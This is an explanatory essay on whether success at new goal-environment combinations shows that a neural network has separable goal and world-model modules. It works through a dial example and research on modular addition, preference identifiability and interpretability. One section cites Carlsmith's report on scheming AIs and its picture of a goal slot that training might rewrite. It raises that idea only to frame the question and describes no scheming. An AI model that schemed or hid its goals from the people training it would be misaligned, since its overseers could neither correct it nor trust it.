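# Whether Generalizing to New Combinations Shows That a Neural Network Is Modular Inside

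## The claim and what its terms mean

Compositional generalization means succeeding on new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows "red ball" and "blue cup" can understand "red cup" without being taught it. To check whether a neural network can do the same, researchers train it on some combinations and test it on others. When the network controls an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, the parts are often goals and environments. For example, an agent might be trained to find a key in a maze and a coin in a warehouse, then tested on finding the coin in the maze.

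Some agents pass tests of this kind, but whether this shows that they are modular inside depends largely on what counts as a component. The argument for modularity is that an agent cannot have memorized how to pursue a familiar goal in a familiar environment if it has never met the two together. On this argument, it must hold its goal in one component and its knowledge of how the world works in another, and combine them when it acts. If that is right, an engineer could replace the goal and leave the knowledge unchanged. The conclusion may be true of some agents even if it does not follow from their behavior.

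### A dial with five positions

For example, an agent controls a dial with positions 0 to 4 by pressing one of five buttons, also numbered 0 to 4. The goal *g* is the position where the dial should end up. The environment is a shift *r*, also from 0 to 4, which the agent can read off a label. Pressing button *b* moves the dial to position (*b* − *r*) mod 5, where "mod 5" means counting around the dial, so that 5 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 4. To reach *g*, the agent must therefore press button (*g* + *r*) mod 5. If the goal is 3 and the shift is 4, the right button is 2.

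Five goals and five shifts make 25 pairings. The goal–environment grid is a table of all the pairings, and each entry is the correct button for that pairing. Suppose the agent trains on 20 pairings, excluding the five on the diagonal, where the goal and the shift are the same number.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0 | 0 (held out) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
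| *g* = 1 | 1 | 2 (held out) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| *g* = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 (held out) | 0 | 1 |
| *g* = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 (held out) | 2 |
| *g* = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (held out) |

In training, each goal appears with four shifts, each shift appears with four goals, and each button is the right answer four times. Only the five pairings on the diagonal are new. An agent that guesses at random gets all five right about once in 3,125 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score. But a perfect score doesn't show how the agent did it, since different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

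Such an agent follows a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that maps its observations and a stated goal to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(*a* | *h*, *g*), the probability of taking action *a* given the history *h* of observations and actions so far and the task *g*. The environment *e* appears in a different expression, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *e*), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′ in that environment. In Zhu's general setting, the agent is given the task but has to infer the environment from experience. With the dial, the agent can read the shift from the label.

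"World model" is a looser term. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions jointly. Here it means only information sufficient to predict what each action will do in each state. For the dial, that could be either the rule (*b* − *r*) mod 5 or a list of 25 facts about where each button leads under each shift.

The definition does not specify where the information is stored. An agent could be just a lookup table of all 25 correct buttons. If the table lists button 2 for goal 3 and shift 4, anyone who trusts the agent to be competent can infer that button 2 takes the dial to position 3 under shift 4. Doing this for every entry recovers the entire world model, although no part of the agent predicts anything. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for goal-conditioned policies that perform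 well on a large set of goals, and its title uses "contain" in this informational sense. Zhu makes the compatible point that a policy and a world model can be two conditional distributions derived from one joint distribution over actions and future observations, so two separate models are not needed.

A monolithic network is one that its designer did not divide into parts. The term often means an ordinary fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) uses such a network as its monolithic baseline. The term describes only the designed architecture, so a monolithic network may still develop an unplanned division of labor during training. Finding out whether it did requires an experiment.

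### What "modular" can mean

A module is a part of a network that does one job and can be removed or changed without disrupting the network's other jobs. But people call networks modular for three different properties, and they can switch from one to another during an argument without anyone noticing.

Architectural modularity is a division into parts that the designer builds in before training. The designer of a dial agent might have one subnetwork receive only the goal, another only the shift, and a third combine their outputs. This division does not determine what each part ends up doing, especially where the parts can exchange information. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied the degree of structural separation in a simple network and found that the parts took on separate functions only when the separation was extreme.

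A neural network is functionally modular if intervening on it after training shows that different parts perform different functions, whatever its architecture. Such experiments are modeled on neuroscience, where the standard is double dissociation, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) explain in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) adds that a network with a properly compositional solution should use different modules for very different functions and the same module each time the same function comes up.

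Suppose someone tampers with the dial's mechanism so that the label "2" now goes with a shift of 4. An agent with a functional world-model component reuses what that component holds about label 2 across all five goals, so one edit there corrects its behavior for all of them. A lookup table needs five edits, one for each goal.

Goals and world models also raise a difficulty that the neuroscience cases mostly avoid. When two tasks have separate scores, an experimenter can see whether one falls while the other holds steady. In the dial task, the agent needs both the goal and the shift to press the right button, so damage to either one ruins the score, and the experimenter can't tell from the score which was damaged. A swap is more informative. The experimenter replaces the internal state that goes with goal 1 with the state that goes with goal 3, then checks that the agent now presses (3 + *r*)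 mod 5 under every shift. The swap has to take place somewhere past the input, because any competent goal-conditioned agent will act differently when given a different goal.

A factored representation is an internal code in which each factor has its own direction or subspace, even if every neuron contributes to several of them. For example, if *g* is the goal and *r* is the shift, one neuron might have activity *g* + *r* and another *g* − *r*. Neither neuron encodes the goal alone, but half their sum is *g* and half their difference is *r*. Raising both activities by the same amount changes the encoded goal without changing the encoded shift.

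Saha and colleagues sort the possibilities into a nested hierarchy. At the strictest level, different computations occupy different neurons. At the next, a rotation of the activity space is enough to separate them, as with the pair of neurons just described. At the loosest, the separating directions need not be at right angles. For example, if two neurons have activities *g* and *g* + *r*, subtracting the first from the second gives the shift, but the directions for the goal and the shift are not perpendicular. They argue that a network's computation can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialized.

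A factored code is weaker than a functional module. If one group of the dial agent's input units carries the goal and another carries the shift, the code at that layer is fully factored, even if everything after it is a lookup table. Deeper in the network, a researcher may train a separate reader that recovers the goal from the activations. This shows that the goal is decodable but does not establish that the rest of the network uses it.

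The inference from success on held-out combinations to separable components needs the functional sense of "modular". The inference is useful because such components would let us change a network's goal and keep its knowledge, which is a claim about what happens when we intervene on the network. A component can be a subspace rather than a patch of neurons, provided that changing it changes one job and leaves the others working.

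### An older version of the argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used an inference from flexible behavior to internal structure to argue against neural networks, then usually called connectionist models, as theories of the mind. They started from what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone learning a language from an enormous phrase book, by contrast, could learn any page without knowing the rest. They argued that the best explanation for systematicity is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They concluded that mental representations must have internal structure, and that a network whose states lack such structure cannot be the right account of the mind.

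Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, set out the resulting challenge as a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to behave systematically, in which case they are poor models of human thought, or they succeed, in which case they merely implement a classical symbol system and offer no rival theory. Chalmers's objection, as they report it, is that the argument would also rule out systematic behavior in networks that implement a symbol system, since these share the features that supposedly prevent it. Yet everyone in the dispute agreed that such networks are possible. Russin and colleagues think recent systems plausibly show that neural networks can behave systematically. It is still an open question what happens inside the networks when they do.

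The reply that matters most here came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Most networks of the time represented a structured object with what amounted to registers. A network that read a seven-letter string, for instance, had seven pools of units, one for each position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how to do without them. His method assigns one vector to each role in a structure and another to each possible filler. It binds a filler to its role by multiplying every element of one vector by every element of the other, and then adds up the results. For the dial with goal 3 and shift 4, the state of the network would be

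*S* = **goal** ⊗ **three** + **shift** ⊗ **four**,

where ⊗ stands for that element-by-element multiplication. If the two role vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles, multiplying *S* by **goal** gives back **three** exactly, because the other term drops out. Every unit may take part in encoding both the goal and the shift, and the structure is all there.

This weakens the older argument as support for the newer one. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic behavior requires structured representations, then something in the agent encodes the goal and the shift as distinct constituents, but the agent need not have separate parts for wanting and knowing.

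### The goal slot

The difference matters in practice to people who study AI safety, because much of their discussion is about what goals a capable system might have and whether training could change them. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith, describes the picture behind this discussion, in which a system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" that includes its world model, its capacity for instrumental reasoning and its other capabilities. On that picture, training can rewrite the contents of the slot, and the engine will smoothly pursue the new goal.

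Carlsmith calls an agent that fits the picture cleanly goal-directed. He contrasts this with messy goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of locally triggered heuristics, impulses and desires. In a messy agent, goals, beliefs and skills are hard to tell apart, and changing the agent's aim might mean reworking much of the agent. Some alignment researchers expect the first highly capable systems to be messy by default, and think designers would have to learn how to build a stable goal slot.

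Carlsmith also gives a version of the inference from flexibility. People can often do a decent job of an arbitrary task they have never done before, which suggests a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and he expects AI systems that match people across diverse tasks to have one too. But he adds that pressure to act quickly within a limited range of situations favors local heuristics, and that a bond trader with well-trained instincts may beat one who reasons out every trade. He places clean and messy at the ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle.

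Two components can be separate in some agents without being separate in a particular trained network. For example, goals and knowledge of the world are separate when a navigation app stores the map and its user supplies the destination. A trained network may contain both goals and knowledge but mix them thoroughly.

### Necessary or sufficient

The inference from generalization to modularity holds only if an agent must have separable goal and world-model components to fill in the diagonal of the grid. A single agent that does so without them refutes the strict version of the claim. Russin and colleagues recount a similar problem about language that the philosopher Gareth Evans faced. A toy language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences. One speaker might know 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has learned 100 separate facts, and both understand every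 sentence. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates. A held-out test on a goal–environment grid follows the same plan. It is good at exposing an agent that has only memorized a list of cases, but an agent that passes could be using any of many mechanisms, and a goal module connected to a world-model module is only one of them.

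Having such components may not be sufficient for an agent to succeed on the held-out pairings. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) finds that modular architectures can learn fully systematic mappings only when the division into modules matches the structure of the data perfectly. If modules do not guarantee success, failure on those pairings does not prove that the modules are missing.

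A few counterexamples don't refute a more modest version of the inference, because evidence can favor a conclusion without entailing it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten modular agents get the diagonal right, and three in ten agents without modules do. Success then triples the odds that an agent is modular. If the second figure is also nine in ten, success doesn't change the odds. The rates that matter are those among agents that training actually produces, and monolithic networks, which are designed without modules, do sometimes generalize to new combinations.

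## Why the same behavior can come from different mechanisms

At least three different machines could press the right button in all 25 cases of the dial task. One of them, the adder, stores the goal in one register and its knowledge of the shift labels in another. To choose a button, it adds the goal to the shift and subtracts 5 if the sum is 5 or more. With goal 3 and shift 4, it gets 7, subtracts 5 and presses button 2. Overwriting the goal register changes the goal without affecting the knowledge of the labels. People who infer modules from generalization usually have this machine in mind.

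The table has no registers and does no arithmetic. It just looks up the right button among its 25 entries.

The arrow network turns each number from 0 to 4 into an arrow of length 1, with the five arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. It uses the same five arrows for goals and for shifts. To choose a button, it adds the goal's arrow and the shift's arrow tip to tail. The sum always lies along one of five lines through the center of the circle, spaced 36 degrees apart, and each line stands for a button. For example, goal 3 is the arrow at 216 degrees and shift 4 is the arrow at 288 degrees. Their sum points at 252 degrees, which is on the same line as 72 degrees. That line is two steps of 36 degrees from zero, so the network presses button 2.

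The arrow network holds the summed arrow in two units, one for each coordinate, and both units mix the goal with the shift. Goal 3 with shift 4 puts them in the same state as goal 4 with shift 3, so you can't tell from that state which number is the goal. An experimenter could turn goal 3 into goal 1 by adding the arrow for 1 minus the arrow for 3, but the same edit would turn shift 3 into shift 1, so it doesn't single out the goal. The goal and the shift arrive on separate inputs, but they do in the table too.

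The three machines agree on all 25 pairings, so no further button press could distinguish them. Testing on the diagonal rules out only a table filled in from the 20 training pairs, because that table has five blanks, while a table copied from the adder would pass.

An agent that treats the grid as a puzzle would also fill in the missing buttons correctly. In the training data, each row lacks exactly one button. Goal 1's row contains 1, 3, 4 and 0, so an agent that assumes every button appears once per row will correctly fill the gap with 2. The same rule completes the whole diagonal without any knowledge of dials.

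In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block based an argument on a much larger table. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. A simple machine then searches the list for a string that begins with the conversation so far and types out the next sentence. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

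A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. That dispute is about what intelligence is. Modularity is an easier case because it is by definition a property of a system's insides, so two systems with the same behavior can differ in modularity.

### The argument from compactness

Nobody could build Block's machine, and its size suggests a better argument for modules. A table needs an entry for every pairing, so its size is the number of goals times the number of environments. A solution that stores each goal and each environment once grows only as their sum. For the dial, the table needs 25 entries and the other solution needs 10. With a thousand goals and a thousand environments, the table needs a million and the other solution needs two thousand. Training also tends to penalize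 waste, for instance through weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that doesn't help reduce the training loss. If training favors compact solutions, and the compact solution stores goals and environments separately, then an agent that succeeds on the held-out pairings probably has separate components for goals and environments.

This is a good argument against tables, but compactness doesn't imply separate components. A solution is compact when it reuses the same machinery across many pairings, and the arrow network does a lot of this. In one respect it is more compact than the adder, since it needs only five arrows, while the adder stores five goals and five shifts.

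That compactness also ties the goal and the shift together. Suppose again that someone tampers with the dial so that the label "2" goes with a shift of 4. Moving arrow 2 to where arrow 4 points would correct the agent's behavior under that label, but it would also make the agent head for position 4 when told to go to position 2. So when goals and environments share structure, pressure toward compactness can work against separability. A monolithic network can also provably represent a compositional family of tasks compactly, so compactness doesn't require built-in modules.

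Real networks do learn the arrow solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers mod 59, which is in effect the dial problem with 59 positions. They used a random 80% of the 3,481 ordered pairs for training and held out the rest. Most runs reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the researchers kept only those, so every network they analyzed had passed a harder version of the diagonal test.

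Many of these networks placed the 59 numbers around circles but used the circles differently. Some ran what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles, the way we add three hours to ten o'clock and get one o'clock. Others ran the Pizza algorithm, the arrow network's method of adding the arrows and finding which slice of the circle the result falls in. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the Clock needs products of the two embeddings (the learned arrows), while the Pizza only adds them.

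The networks all learned the same task with a perfect score, but which algorithm they learned depended on details of their design. A transformer's attention mechanism lets one input control how much weight another receives, which gives the network a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues found that networks learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was held constant and the Clock algorithm when they used ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they found a sharp transition, which came at a higher strength in wider networks.

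The two algorithms do leave different traces in the scores that the network assigns to its candidate answers. For inputs *a* and *b* and a candidate answer *c*, the scores from one circle are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza comes from the length of the summed arrow, which shrinks toward zero when the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. So someone who sees only the winning answer can't distinguish the algorithms, but someone who sees all the scores can, provided they have already worked out what each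 algorithm would produce.

The same experiments offer some support for the idea that training removes parts a network doesn't need. Because a Pizza is unreliable on nearly opposite pairs, the constant-attention network used several circles at once. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%. Early in training, helper circles also compensated for the main circles' weaknesses. Removing one helper partway through training cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. By the end the helpers hardly mattered, and Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay had pruned them.

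The trimming did not separate the two numbers, however. In one Pizza network whose weights the researchers traced in detail, the hidden units fell into groups, each serving a single circle with little interference from the others. That is a kind of modularity, but every group handled both numbers. A dial agent built this way would have modules but no goal module. In a variant of the experiment, the network could learn different arrows for the first and second numbers. It often lined the two sets up anyway, though they could still be edited separately.

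A follow-up, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that Clocks and Pizzas are the same algorithm at a higher level of description. In both, each cluster of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the clusters together identify the answer through an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This higher-level algorithm, too, divides the work by spacing rather than between the two numbers being added. Many networks, however, used no circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect held-out accuracy had the circular arrangement, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later work.

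### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

The appeal to compactness also has a formal version, which is that we should accept the simplest account of what an agent wants and how it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that simplicity doesn't pick out a unique account. They were interested in machines that learn human preferences by watching people act. They represent what a person wants as a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skill, foresight and bias. The pair (*p*, *R*) explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The division between *R* and *p* is close to the one between a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine.

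An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the available data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer with perfect knowledge of an agent's policy and environment cannot identify how that policy splits into a reward function and a planner, which maps rewards to policies. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy regardless.

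Take a dial agent that moves the dial to position 3 under every shift. All of these pairs explain it perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 for reaching position 3, otherwise 0 | The agent wants position 3 and knows how to get there |
| Indifferent: same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing and has five reflexes |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each button it in fact presses, otherwise 0 | The agent likes button 3 under shift 0, button 4 under shift 1, and so on |
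| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each button it in fact presses, otherwise 0 | The agent dislikes those buttons and always picks what it dislikes |
| Competent, reversed | −1 for reaching position 3, otherwise 0 | The agent wants to avoid position 3 and always does the worst thing for itself |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate and argue, surprisingly, that simplicity doesn't rule them out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains, since applying the planner to the reward gives back the policy. But a short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The program for the reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer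 than the program for the sensible one.

The result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language that gives any chosen pair a one-symbol name. The theorems therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as negation have short programs, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. They also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all our biases. This doesn't apply to the dial agent, which has no biases to describe. Its competent pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones, so we still can't use simplicity to choose between them.

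A goal–environment grid supplies evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. Their observer sees one policy and never learns what the person was trying to do. On the grid, the experimenter states the goal, changes it and watches what happens. An indifferent planner would press the same buttons for goal 1 as for goal 3, so we can rule it out if the presses differ. We can also rule out the reversed pair if we assume that being told "position 3" gives the agent a reason to reach position 3. That is an assumption about what the instruction means, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumption beyond behavior and simplicity is needed. They also cite work that learns the planner with supervision.

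Success with the five held-out pairings on the diagonal is evidence that the agent's behavior follows a general rule. The hypothesis that the agent heads for the stated position predicts all five presses, while a list of the 20 buttons it favored in training predicts none of them.

The agent's behavior across the grid isn't evidence about where the rule is implemented. We can always treat the stated goal as another feature of the situation, like the shift label. The grid then describes a single policy over 25 situations, and the degenerate pairs all fit it again. For example, the agent could simply like button 2 when the instruction is 3 and the label is 4, and so on through the table. Observing many stated goals can identify the function from a goal and an environment to an action. But the adder, the table and the arrow network all compute that function, so we have to look inside to find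 out which one the agent uses.

### The same code in a different basis

Looking inside brings in an ambiguity of its own. Suppose one neuron in the adder has activity *g*, the goal, and another has activity *r*, the shift. The next layer gives each a weight of 1 and so receives *g* + *r*. Now multiply the pair of activities by any invertible matrix *A* and multiply the next layer's weights *W* by its inverse. Since

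(*W* *A*⁻¹)(*A* *h*) = *W* *h*

for every activity pattern *h*, the next layer receives exactly what it received before, and no output changes on any input. Choose *A* so that the two neurons carry *g* + *r* and *g* − *r*. The next layer's new weights turn out to be 1 and 0, which means it reads the sum neuron and ignores the difference neuron.

When neurons are silenced one at a time (their activity is set to 0), the original network looks modular, but the altered one seems to use a single neuron for everything. In the original, silencing the goal neuron makes the agent behave as if its goal were always 0, and silencing the shift neuron makes it behave as if the shift were always 0. In the altered network, silencing the sum neuron makes the agent press button 0 every time, and silencing the difference neuron has no effect.

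Yet the code is just as factored in both networks, because the goal and the shift still have their own directions in the altered one. So whether single neurons look modular depends on the basis, the axes along which the network happens to represent its activity. Fewer changes of basis preserve the network's behavior where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative activities with zero, the only changes that automatically preserve it are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors.

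A difference in basis is harmless because an experimenter can still find the same structure by looking for directions instead of neurons, but other internal differences matter. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes the large class of representations that produce the same outputs from the smaller class that also respond the same way to interventions. The adder and the table produce the same outputs but respond differently to interventions, since correcting one shift label takes one edit in the adder and five in the table.

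Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks draw pictures by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its color as output, so one finished picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron's activity also makes a picture. They started with a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in small steps. The resulting skull is effectively identical to the original.

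In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the network builds the whole skull from just 24 distinct patterns. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetric pattern in any of its 12 inner layers, only in the final picture, and changing almost any weight smears the skull into something meaningless. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

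The trained network might still look orderly in some other basis. The paper tests this by plotting the network's activity along the directions in which it varies most, and by changing its weights in random directions instead of one at a time. Under these weight changes, the trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the evolved network's skull image still varied in sensible ways. This makes it unlikely that the trained network is orderly in another basis, at least one related to the original by a change as simple as a rotation.

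The skulls are also evidence against the premise that training favors compact solutions. The evolved network shows that the architecture could support a compact solution, but ordinary training produced a wasteful one. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that this happens because few of the representations that solve a given problem are unified and factored. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) therefore adds a second, learned training objective intended to push networks toward regular patterns.

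But Kumar and colleagues trained their network on every pixel of one picture, so it never had to handle a held-out combination, and a wasteful solution carried no penalty. A network that has to fill in the diagonal of a grid is under more pressure to find shared structure. Their evidence about language models is also thin. In three trials of each sum, GPT-3, a model from 2020, always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always added up chickens, ducks and geese incorrectly, which suggests that it did not use one procedure for both.

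### Whether full access settles the question

In a small enough network, a researcher can examine every weight and try every intervention. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an exhaustive search leaves a single correct account of how the network works. Their leading example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers wanted to know which steps the network performs, and where.

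Researchers searched a network with six hidden neurons for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is deleted. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step that matched its activity, and found an average of about 536 ways to do this per circuit. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

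They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. A match counted only if copying the state of those neurons from one input's run into another's changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different places. The same kind of swap would test whether a dial agent has a goal component.

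As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the swap method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one account by the swap method, and none did by the circuit method. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the accounts to one either.

Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for studies of agents on a goal–environment grid, since these agents also use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues caution that toy networks may mislead about large ones, though they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026)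 has since examined real models and found many alternative circuits where a model is uncertain and fewer where it is confident.

Stricter standards might reduce the number of explanations that qualify. Méloux and colleagues suggest causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a network's states to the variables of a simpler algorithm so that interventions on either have corresponding effects. Unlike their swap test, full causal abstraction must account for every state of the network, including the parts that an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but argues that other theory is needed too, partly because causal abstraction either holds or fails, while explanations can be partly right.

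Méloux and colleagues also consider the more relaxed view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This view suits the question about goals and world models fairly well. Suppose two incompatible accounts place the dial agent's goal in different groups of neurons. If an engineer swaps the state of either group and the agent then pursues the new goal under every shift, she has the control that separability was supposed to give her, whichever account is true. Her control would fail if a second copy of the goal elsewhere in the network took over only on inputs she hadn't tried.

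## Theorems on what competence at many goals requires an agent to know

Anyone who knows which buttons a reliable dial agent presses can work out where every button leads. Several recent theorems extend this idea to much harder tasks. Given how well an agent does at many goals, they show how much information about the environment its policy must contain, whatever mechanism produces the policy.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation of the world, because an agent can react to the world itself. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 to prove the opposite, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* points out that they proved much less. They showed that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always takes the same action in the same state. They counted any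 such policy as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state.

The 2025 paper sets a stricter standard, under which a world model must give the probability, to within a stated error, that each action will turn one state into another.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. For example, suppose the dial is worn. Under shift 4, button 2 now moves it from position 0 to position 3 only 70% of the time, instead of every time, and otherwise the dial stays at 0. The theorem implies that we can work out a number close to 70% from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent.

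The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually, and they can also specify an action. A sequential goal consists of several simple goals to be achieved in a fixed order. A composite goal is achieved by completing any one of several sequences. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a composite goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

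The agent can be imperfect, and its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth *n*, and that it never chooses its actions at random.

The proof uses composite goals that work like bets. For the worn dial, an experimenter could set the agent this goal:

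- Either press button 2 first, and then, in 20 tries of button 2 from position 0, reach position 3 at most *k* times.
- Or press button 1 first, and then, in 20 tries of button 2 from position 0, reach position 3 more than *k* times.

The agent's first press doesn't count as a try but commits it to one of the two options, so the experimenter can see which one the agent considers more promising. "More than *k*" is more likely when *k* is small, and "at most *k*" is more likely when *k* is large. With a 70% success rate, "more than 13" has a probability of 0.61, but "more than 14" has a probability of only 0.42. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 14. The paper's algorithm finds the switching point, subtracts one half and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 13.5/20, or 0.675.

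An agent with δ = 0.1 would have to switch at the same point. With δ = 0.4, it would be allowed to choose the worse option when that option is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one, as it is at *k* = 13 and *k* = 14. It could then switch anywhere from 13 to 15, giving an estimate from 0.625 to 0.725.

More tries make the estimate more precise. Each try adds two steps to the goal, one to press the button in the right position and one to get the specified result, and the opening press adds one more. Twenty tries therefore make a goal of depth 41. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

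|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.053 at depth 201. Longer goals can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best agent, but at depth 1,801 its choices would still reveal *P* to within about 0.053.

Rare events are an exception. For *P* = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 201 is slightly larger than *P*, so a competent agent might not know that the event can happen. But if a button always works or never works, the bound is zero.

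To recover everything about the worn dial under one shift, an experimenter would repeat the procedure for all 125 combinations of starting position, button and resulting position. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at the goals used in these questions, a small fraction of all goals of the same depth.

The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. The paper calls them myopic and proves that even a perfect myopic policy gives no bounds on the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent must be at position 3 after a single press. It will press button 2 whether that button gets it there 90% of the time or 30%, as long as no other button is more likely to. Its choice reveals which button is best but not how good that button is. If all the buttons have the same effects, every policy is optimal and none reveals what those effects are.

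The original dial agent is also myopic, since each of its goals takes one press. We could infer how the environment works from its choices only because we assumed that it always succeeds, which means that each button it presses works with probability 1. If we had assumed only that it does as well as possible, the buttons it presses might sometimes fail.

The researchers also tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The test used a simpler kind of bet, in which an agent chose between getting a certain outcome several times in a row and avoiding it several times in a row. With every amount of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about them.

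The procedure worked anyway. As the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 200, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents with the most experience. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper goals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

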